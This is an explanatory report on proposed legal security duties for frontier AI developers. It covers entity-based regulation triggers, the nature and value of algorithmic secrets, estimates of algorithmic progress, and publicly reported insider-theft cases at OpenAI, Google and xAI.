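# Security obligations of frontier AI developers: protecting algorithmic secrets and detecting insider sabotage

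## What are developer-level security obligations?

A developer-level security obligation is a legal duty on an AI company to protect its research, internal systems and safeguards, regardless of which models it is building. Many AI rules are narrower and cover a single model, which the company must test before release, or a single use, such as a bank's use of AI to decide on loans. This report covers frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

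Frontier AI developers hold assets that an adversary might want to steal or sabotage. These include a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished techniques that materially improve AI systems, and they run safety-critical systems, which are internal tools that test models for dangerous abilities, monitor for misuse and control access. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the developer's premises, systems or information, including contractors. Some legal and policy texts also count AI agents as insiders.

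Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of information from its integrity. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, because someone obtains information they should not have. The company's own copy is unchanged and may show no sign of the theft. Sabotage is a loss of integrity, and it can happen without any information leaving the company. For example, an engineer could secretly edit the code that scores a safety test so that a failing model passes. Limits on copying files would not stop her, because she copies nothing, and she may be authorized to open the file she edits.

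The legal argument for placing such duties on the company comes from a paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, published in July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, where, according to the magazine Persuasion, he became the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan.

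### Regulating by model, by use or by company

A regulatory law has a trigger, which determines whom it covers, and substance, meaning the obligations it imposes on them. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute over this proposal depends on the distinction.

Model-based regulation applies to models with a certain property, usually training compute above a threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which the bill defined as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is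 currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks. Developers can also estimate it before training starts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the correlation is weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and performs better with more computing time per question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, which Pistillo and Villalobos had identified, to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

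Counting the operations is also hard. A rule has to settle whether to include the compute that generated synthetic training data, whether a failed run counts twice if the company restarts it from a checkpoint, and whether a cheap model is covered if a covered AI system discovered its more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each question has several answers, that different states will choose different ones, and that companies will have reason to prefer whichever keeps them outside the law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports this concern, explaining that a rule that leaves out recomputation and discarded branches of work would let a developer hide substantial portions of its process.

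A law could name the dangerous property directly and regulate any model that shows it. The Center for Data Innovation favours something close to this. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a dynamic definition based on risky capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company that finds danger in its own model thereby brings itself under the law, and so has a reason not to look. A government-maintained definition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because dangerous abilities tend to emerge during training, when the developer is usually the only one able to notice them. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a trigger based on clearly demonstrated danger might be reasonable if legislators framed it cautiously.

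Use-based regulation places duties on what people do with a model rather than on the model itself. For example, Texas's HB 1709, a bill under active consideration until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system's decision could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities, including employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small firm advertising a job on social media might plausibly have owed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A more basic problem for security is that a theft or act of sabotage at the company that built a model will already have happened by the time anyone uses it, and the user has no way to detect it.

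Under entity-based regulation, the characteristics of a company determine whether the rules apply to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banking with medicines, where the law applies to each drug. Once a factory has shipped a pill, the manufacturer can do little to make that pill more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think a frontier developer is much more like a bank, since its products change constantly and their safety depends on how the firm is run from day to day.

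### Three failures that rules about models miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three cases in which a serious risk does not depend on the properties of any model. Without such cases, the analogy would be only suggestive.

In one, a developer poorly guards an extremely powerful algorithmic secret, and a foreign adversary steals it and trains powerful models of its own. The developer may have tested every model it released and complied with every rule about them, but the secret is not a property of any of those models. It may predate the first model that uses it, or improve several at once. By contrast, a law about models can easily require developers to guard the weights of the models it covers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British options, proposes requirements that scale with training compute, including a cybersecurity duty to prevent model theft. That wording clearly covers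 the weights, but it is doubtful that it covers a technique that exists in a few researchers' heads and notebooks. A statute also can't simply list the techniques companies must protect, because the list would help a thief.

In another, the developer fails to vet employees and new hires, and one of them sabotages the firm's internal safety-critical systems. The paper later describes a worse variant, in which an insider secretly takes over the process the company uses to detect worrying behaviour in its models. Rules about models can miss this problem and also give false assurance. A law might require safety tests, and the company might run them and submit the results, even though the tests no longer measured anything. The law relies on the company's testing systems but does nothing to protect them, and the same systems will be used to check later models.

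In the last case, a developer "secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal governance mechanism" that existed to guard against such risks. Unlike the thief or rogue employee in the other two cases, the people responsible have full authority to act, so background checks and access limits are useless against their decision. A duty to tell somebody outside the company before removing the safeguard might help, as might a rule requiring more than one person to make the decision.

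All three are hypothetical, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite no incident for any of them. Their argument doesn't need one, because it concerns only which risks a rule can cover. But how much a legislator should care about these risks does depend on how often they occur.

The paper gives two further examples, both involving combinations of models. A developer might own a highly capable autonomous model with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model with some. Each might look tolerable by itself, but letting them work together would be dangerous. Whether that happens depends on the company's security and on how it monitors its internal deployments. Similarly, dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, though none of them would cross a compute threshold.

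Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from an auditing perspective in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend examining a company's safety and security practices as a whole, and they warn against "abstraction errors", or judging an organisation's overall risk from one component in isolation. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together, and that even a model that never reaches an outside customer can lead to harm. Their support is not wholly independent, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's several dozen listed authors, though being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

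### The billion-dollar trigger and the hybrid

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory language for an entity-based trigger. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research and development means developing or training advanced models on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing something that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above typical human cognition. They call the language illustrative. A legislature could change the figure, count only compute spending, or combine several tests.

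They argue that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and concentrate a regulator's scarce expertise on a handful of firms. They also say that the law would need updating less often, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than the models do, and that generalist legislators could follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods. A spending threshold may also suit security in particular, because a company's research budget probably tracks how many valuable discoveries it holds, and how many people can access them, better than the compute behind any one model does.

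The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that also uses company spending as a trigger. The bill has no compute test and covers companies that spend at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on one model. Its annual threshold is a tenth of the Carnegie one, which shows how much room there is for disagreement over the amount.

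Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which a law could keep a model-based trigger but impose company-wide obligations. Any developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations would have to address its governance, its insider-threat detection and its risky activities more broadly. Such a law would still have the problems of counting compute, and they regard it as a possible intermediate step toward a company-based trigger. California's SB 53, now in force, already combines the two kinds of test by adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold.

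The hybrid approach deserves more attention than the few paragraphs it gets. It shows that the stolen secret, the saboteur and the abolished safeguard are reasons to impose certain kinds of duties, but don't determine what should trigger them. A legislator who finds the billion-dollar test unconvincing can keep the compute threshold and still impose every security duty the three cases call for.

### Who would escape?

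The most obvious way for a developer to avoid a spending test is to divide its research budget among several corporations so that none of them spends a billion dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this tactic. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a corporation and hold its owners responsible for its debts. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and liabilities of related companies, labour law can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer, and banking law considers whether companies are under common control. They add that evasion would be unusually easy to spot because the industry has so few credible members.

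That last point is persuasive, but the doctrines are of mixed value. In two of the cases Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* on veil-piercing and *In re Owens Corning* on bankruptcy, the appeal court refused to disregard the corporate boundaries. Courts also apply veil-piercing and consolidation after the event, to decide who pays, whereas a security duty has to bind before anything goes wrong. The banking approach is the better model because its rules set out the test of control in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer elsewhere to "closely related groups of entities", but their sample clause contains no such test, and a real statute would need one.

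Spending is also hard to measure and verify. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* observes that several parties increasingly train a model in turn, so no single party bears the whole cost. a16z is a venture capital firm with an interest in protecting start-ups, and it is arguing against cost tests in general, but the observation is fair. It is less of a problem for a test of a company's yearly spending than for a test of what one model cost. Verification is harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a New York law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which was followed by widespread "null compliance". Research spending is recorded in a company's own books, so a regulator would need some power to inspect them.

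That report, which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, also criticizes this type of trigger, calling generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It warns that they may miss small firms that build influential and risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and may cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an earlier draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI agree that compute thresholds, combined with other metrics, are preferable. They say a good trigger should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and stay flexible, and that compute still does well on the first three because, for any fixed amount of computing time per question, a model with more training tends to perform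 better.

Both documents predate the Carnegie paper, and parts of their criticism don't apply to it. The California group was considering "customary" measures such as headcount, which don't separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business. A test that counts only spending on general-purpose AI research largely avoids covering those who are merely curious about AI. Arnold and Bernardo also say that the special challenges of these models come from the models themselves, not from their creators. That may be right about misuse, but it is hard to defend for theft and sabotage, where the creator's behavior is what matters.

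According to an article in Lawfare, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other Chinese developers are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. If so, spending is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan say compute is. Algorithmic secrets are often valuable because they make good models cheaper to build, so a small laboratory with one brilliant technique might be a very attractive target yet spend far less than a billion dollars. A compute threshold would probably miss it too. Brundage and colleagues accept that all such proxies are imperfect, but say that compute, revenue and spending tests are popular because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of capability.

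Ball and Ramakrishnan regard underinclusion as perhaps the more concerning objection. Dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help a wide range of people make biological weapons. Rules for the largest developers would then be inadequate, though in their view still necessary, because the most advanced systems would still pose their own risks. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They consider a second entity-based regime for firms just behind the frontier, which would work only while there were few such firms. They also consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international coordination. They say heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient would be amply justified in such a world.

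### From disclosure to nuclear-style supervision

The Carnegie paper proposes a structure for regulation but does not endorse any particular duty for the companies it would cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree about the details, and their other work suggests that they do. Ball has separately proposed that developers could opt in to certification by government-licensed private bodies and receive protection from certain lawsuits in return, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A footnote in the Carnegie paper contrasts that proposal with Ramakrishnan's work, as differing views on whether regulation should displace ordinary liability for harm or harness it.

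The paper instead describes a range of possible obligations. The lightest are disclosure duties, under which a developer might have to report to the public or the government on its riskiest activities, including how it assesses and monitors insider threats and high-stakes internal uses of its models. Reports could be due at regular intervals, with extra ones for major decisions, so that reporting would not depend on what counts as a "new" model. Stricter obligations might require a developer to adopt a protocol for managing risks, and then to build an organisation capable of enforcing it, for example with a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would be supervision like that of nuclear power stations, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspections, security clearances for staff and intensive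 formal training.

The two authors come closest to a recommendation when they write that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem prudent and warranted". They are more guarded about the security practices themselves. They argue that an entity-based law can cover governance procedures, the handling of algorithmic secrets and the detection of insider threats, but add that "it is not obvious how, if at all, to regulate such practices and decisions". They claim only that the basic design of the law should not rule out in advance any regulation of them. Disclosure also creates a security risk, because a company that publishes a full account of how it monitors its staff shows a would-be saboteur what to avoid. Even the lightest duty on the list therefore requires a decision about who gets to read the report.

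## What is an algorithmic secret, and what does a thief gain from one?

The Carnegie paper's case of the stolen secret depends on what counts as a secret and how much it would help a thief. The most detailed definition comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which uses the term "algorithmic insight". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar features. The definition covers both the idea and the working code.

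RAND sorts insights into three groups, according to when a developer uses them. The first group improves training itself. In a mixture-of-experts design, for example, each piece of text passes through only a few parts of a large network, so a developer can build a bigger model without a matching rise in computation. The second group applies after the main training run. With low-rank adaptation, engineers leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional numbers, which lowers the cost of specializing a model. The third group makes finished models faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them, which can take less time than having the large model write every word. The groups overlap. RAND lists distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, under both training and deployment.

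The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights during training, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. A new way of filtering a collection of web pages counts as an insight, even though the collection itself doesn't. RAND sets no threshold for what is "material", and leaves each company to decide which of its insights are sensitive. That may be enough for a security team, but a law using the definition would have to specify who decides.

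### Six properties of a secret

Secrets differ greatly in how easily they leak and how much they are worth. RAND describes six properties that matter, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) illustrates them well. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Suppose a company had developed this method and nobody had yet published it.

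A small, simple technique is easy to steal because one person can memorize it. The description of RLHF above takes one sentence, but a thief who knew only the basic idea would still have to run experiments to make it work, since the choice of training algorithm affects how stable the process is and how good the results are. Access, in RAND's scheme, means how many people need to know the technique to do their jobs. For RLHF, these people would include researchers, engineers and the staff who instruct the human raters. The raters themselves might guess what their comparisons were for.

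The medium is the form a secret takes, such as source code, design documents, slides for executives or an expert's memory. RLHF would probably exist in all of these, and a thief might need only one. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product. Customers would notice that the company's model followed instructions unusually well, but they couldn't tell from its answers how the company had achieved this. By contrast, RAND considers the concept of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, easy to notice and reverse-engineer.

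Transferability and shelf life affect how valuable a secret is more than how exposed it is. RLHF is highly transferable, because it can improve almost any language model that the thief trains. Shelf life is how long the secret stays valuable, which depends on how soon a better technique replaces it or a competitor finds it independently. No better technique soon replaced RLHF. Researchers published the core method in 2017, and OpenAI was still building on it in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It is harder to judge how long a competitor would have needed to find RLHF independently, because the method was published.

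RAND finds no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to steal. Participants in its workshop said that an insight like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The finding rests on the judgement of a small group of experts rather than a count of actual secrets, though the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is consistent with it.

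### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

A thief can use stolen weights immediately and adapt the model to new purposes without further research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that stealing a finished American model could be far more attractive to an adversary than building one, because frontier training runs are very expensive and need hardware that export controls restrict. But the stolen model soon falls behind. The same article says that to stay at the leading edge, the adversary would have to steal each new internal model as soon as it was ready, instead of waiting for the public release.

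An algorithmic secret can improve every model a thief builds after stealing it, though it doesn't give the thief a model to run. A spy who had learned RLHF early, for example, would have kept benefiting from it in each new generation of models. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

But a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a secret. A thief without them might still sell the technique to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one particular weakness. These requirements are heaviest for training secrets, so those mostly help states and large companies. Many post-training and deployment techniques need few resources, and a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download.

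The two kinds of theft also overlap, because a thief who gets a model's weights may learn some of the techniques used to make it, even if the company has protected its research notes.

### The value of a year's secrets

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model to the same standard. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers. They fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, and in which better methods multiply the effective size of both by a constant factor each year. This let them separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about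 every eight months.

If the requirement halves every h months, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2^(12/h). If h is eight, the multiplier is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A thief who is exactly one year behind a developer and steals every technique behind that year's progress could then use $100 million of computing to train a model that would previously have taken $280 million. For two years' techniques, the multiplier would be eight. The study's 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the multiplier for one year's techniques could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3.

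Those data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long initial run on large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method on newer models, placing 179 of them on a single scale of capability based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. It estimates how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On average, a model gained 0.168 points whenever its compute rose by a factor of e, about 2.7. Better methods alone added about 0.297 points a year at the frontier. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

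The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from having only three model families. LLaMA 2 implies a gain of four times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies twenty. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest capability, the central estimate rose to nine, with a range from 3 to 40.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. It reviews published estimates of progress, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho was a lead author of both studies above, so his essay isn't an independent check on them. His best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and concedes that his 2024 paper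 wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. He says correcting this might make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

Other methods give still more varied estimates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of running models at a fixed level of performance fell. They used only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware, which left a gain of about three times a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held data and model size fixed and found a gain of only 1.6 times.

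*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, is at the other extreme. It follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and averages the trends using subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thinks 60× is too high but 3× is too low.

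The table applies these central estimates to a thief who is a year behind and to one who is six months behind.

| Estimate | What it measures | Value of one year's techniques | Value of six months' techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 1.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | 1.7× |
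| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training, judged by benchmark scores | 6× | 2.4× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 3.2× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level | 60× | 7.7× |

Excluding the lowest and highest estimates, a year's worth of new techniques is equivalent to having roughly three to ten times as much compute. Even a tenfold gain wouldn't necessarily let the thief catch up with the victim. RAND reports that training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a thief who stole a year's techniques but had only the compute the victim used a year earlier would still have about a fifth of the victim's current compute.

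### Why a thief would probably gain less

These calculations give an upper bound, because they assume that the thief lacked all of the year's progress and could use every part of it. Some of that progress is public, and a thief gains only from the unpublished part. The 2024 estimate relies largely on published papers, so it measures what the whole field learned, much of which anyone could read. If half of a year's progress, counted in doublings, were already public, the theft would be worth 1.7 times the compute instead of 2.8, or 3.2 instead of 10 on Epoch AI's figure. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it has probably changed as companies have become more secretive.

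The thief might also have found the technique without stealing it. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1, about four months after o1 came out. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that openly downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. That gap also reflects differences in computing power and data, so it only roughly indicates how long a secret lasts. But if a rival would have caught up in six months anyway, the theft saves it six months, however long the victim spent on the research.

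Other techniques are of little use to a thief with less computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which takes more compute for either design.

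They estimate that two changes of this kind, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, produced 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, a small group that stole a frontier company's methods would benefit much less than the company did, while a government with large data centres would get nearly all of the benefit. Epoch AI points out that the estimate extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to training runs of 10^23, so it should be treated with some caution.

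The same experiments showed that techniques overlap. Combining several improvements gave little more than a third of the gain that multiplying their separate effects would predict. A thief who already has good methods should therefore expect less from each additional one.

Ho argues that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including synthetic data, and notes that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. Some of the progress may therefore not consist of techniques. A thief who stole a method for choosing or producing data would benefit from it, but would still have to buy or make the data.

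The upper bound of 2.8 applies only to the value of a year's pre-training secrets, because the 2024 estimate leaves out post-training and deployment techniques. Some of the most valuable secrets may now be of those kinds, so a company's full set of secrets could be worth more. Reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

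### What DeepSeek does and doesn't show

RAND uses DeepSeek to illustrate how good techniques can make up for a shortage of hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits three techniques for the success of DeepSeek-V3, which was the best open pretrained model of its time and used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. The techniques were an improved form of mixture-of-experts, a change to the attention mechanism, and training the model to predict several words ahead.

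This is good evidence that techniques matter, but it doesn't show that a frontier model costs only a few million dollars. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. A thief who stole the final recipe would avoid some of the cost of earlier experiments, but would still need many of the same machines and engineers.

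DeepSeek's results may not have been a sudden leap, since Epoch AI sees them as part of a familiar pattern in which models of a given quality become about three times cheaper to develop each year. The tenfold saving is relative to one rival, which may not have been especially efficient. The results are not evidence of theft, because a capable research team can invent its own techniques and build on published ones. DeepSeek then published its methods, so competitors could learn from them without stealing anything.

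### Who is harmed when techniques spread?

When a broadly useful technique leaks, the company that developed it usually loses money. RAND calls it "highly contested" whether society also loses, and takes no position. A company already has a strong reason to protect secrets whose loss would hurt only itself, so the case for a legal duty is stronger if a leak would also harm other people.

One argument for controlling the spread of algorithmic secrets is that efficiency gains make dangerous abilities cheaper along with useful ones. Ho describes one way that help with biological weapons could spread, which worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. Soon after frontier models can give such help, training could become so cheap that novices can build such models themselves. In that case, a company could not prevent the harm by refusing dangerous requests and protecting its own weights. Another concern is that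 a country unable to buy the best chips could use stolen techniques to get more from the chips it has.

Most techniques, however, have no particular connection with weapons. A method that makes models cheaper to train also makes them cheaper for hospitals and universities, and open publication lets other researchers test the work and build on it. Secrecy can also reduce safety. RLHF made models both more useful and better at following their developers' intentions. If only one company had known the method, more models might have behaved badly.

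Much of this disagreement is about timing. A six-month delay helps a good deal if governments and other companies can use it to prepare for a dangerous new capability, and very little otherwise. The value of secrecy also depends on the secret. A post-training technique that gave an openly available model skill in weapons design would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The public case for secrecy is much weaker for a technique that only cuts the cost of running a chatbot, even if the technique is very valuable to its owner. RAND expects the balance to shift as AI systems acquire new abilities, so a company might have to reconsider a secret's importance long after discovering it.

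## How do secrets leave AI companies?

In most publicly known cases, the person accused of taking an AI company's secrets worked for that company. The cases are few, and some rest on allegations that no court has yet tested. They also involve hardware, business plans and recorded conversations more often than training techniques, so they are an imperfect guide to the theft that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan.

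### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty.

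Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in the room, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Those meetings often covered proprietary research, product plans, the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments. The release describes the usual topics of these meetings, not what the device recorded.

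The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains how OpenAI identified an employee, Alfozan, as a suspect after someone placed a recorder in a conference room that had no camera. Cameras elsewhere in its offices had filmed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI used its own AI models to study the device and trace its origin. It also put a camera in the room, which, the FBI says, filmed him entering and checking behind the television. In early October, staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed him on the day of his arrest.

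OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Those categories don't include spoken conversations, and a recording of a research discussion could contain an algorithmic secret.

In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors described a much larger collection of recordings, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), a Bloomberg report. They said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Many of these involved "what may be trade secrets", according to the filing. He also appeared to have kept AI-generated transcripts, uploaded at least some recordings to a cloud storage service, and photographed a confidential document about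 a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours of audio and says at least one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government.

OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder on about 28 September, so its staff found it within roughly two days, during what Antena 3 calls a routine check. But if the prosecutors are right about the other files, Alfozan had already been recording meetings for weeks without anyone noticing.

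### How the OpenAI case stands

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. They don't need to prove that any conversation contained a trade secret or that a foreign government benefited.

Prosecutors have been less consistent about whether the engineer did anything worse. In mid-November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since an employee can possess such material without having stolen it, but the second points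 towards a more serious charge that prosecutors have not brought.

Much of the argument over bail concerned Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan, his wife and their son had one-way tickets there for 12 October. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. His lawyers replied that his wife had to leave the United States because her work permission had ended, and that he was about to start parental leave. They deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive.

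Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. On 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with a curfew and an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Files copied from Google

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerns hardware. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges that he had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies based in China. The files described the chips and data centres that Google uses to train and run AI models. They would help a rival build the machines, but not necessarily train a better model on them.

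The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department later obtained a new indictment that sorted the material into seven categories of trade secret. It charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that involves benefit to a foreign government. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

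Google was also among the alleged victims in a second case. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that a grand jury indicted three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, for conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. According to L'Orient Today, the Google material related to processors for its Pixel phones, so the case involves a frontier AI developer but not its AI research. Prosecutors say the two Ghandalis copied hundreds of files to personal devices and outside messaging platforms, and that the engineers tried to destroy the evidence.

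Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. Prosecutors allege that she and Khosravi travelled to Iran that December, and that a personal device associated with her was used there to open the documents. If so, Google stopped her from copying more documents but could not recover those she had already taken.

### Messages at OpenAI and a lawsuit by xAI

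Two other cases involved information closer to algorithmic secrets. In the first, early in 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but it did not announce the break-in or report it to the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times made the break-in public more than a year later.

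In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In a civil suit like this one, the company itself has to bring the claim and prove it. A company can act quickly when it suspects a departing employee, but it decides whether to sue based on its own interests. A company that wants to avoid publicity can stay silent, as OpenAI did about the intrusion.

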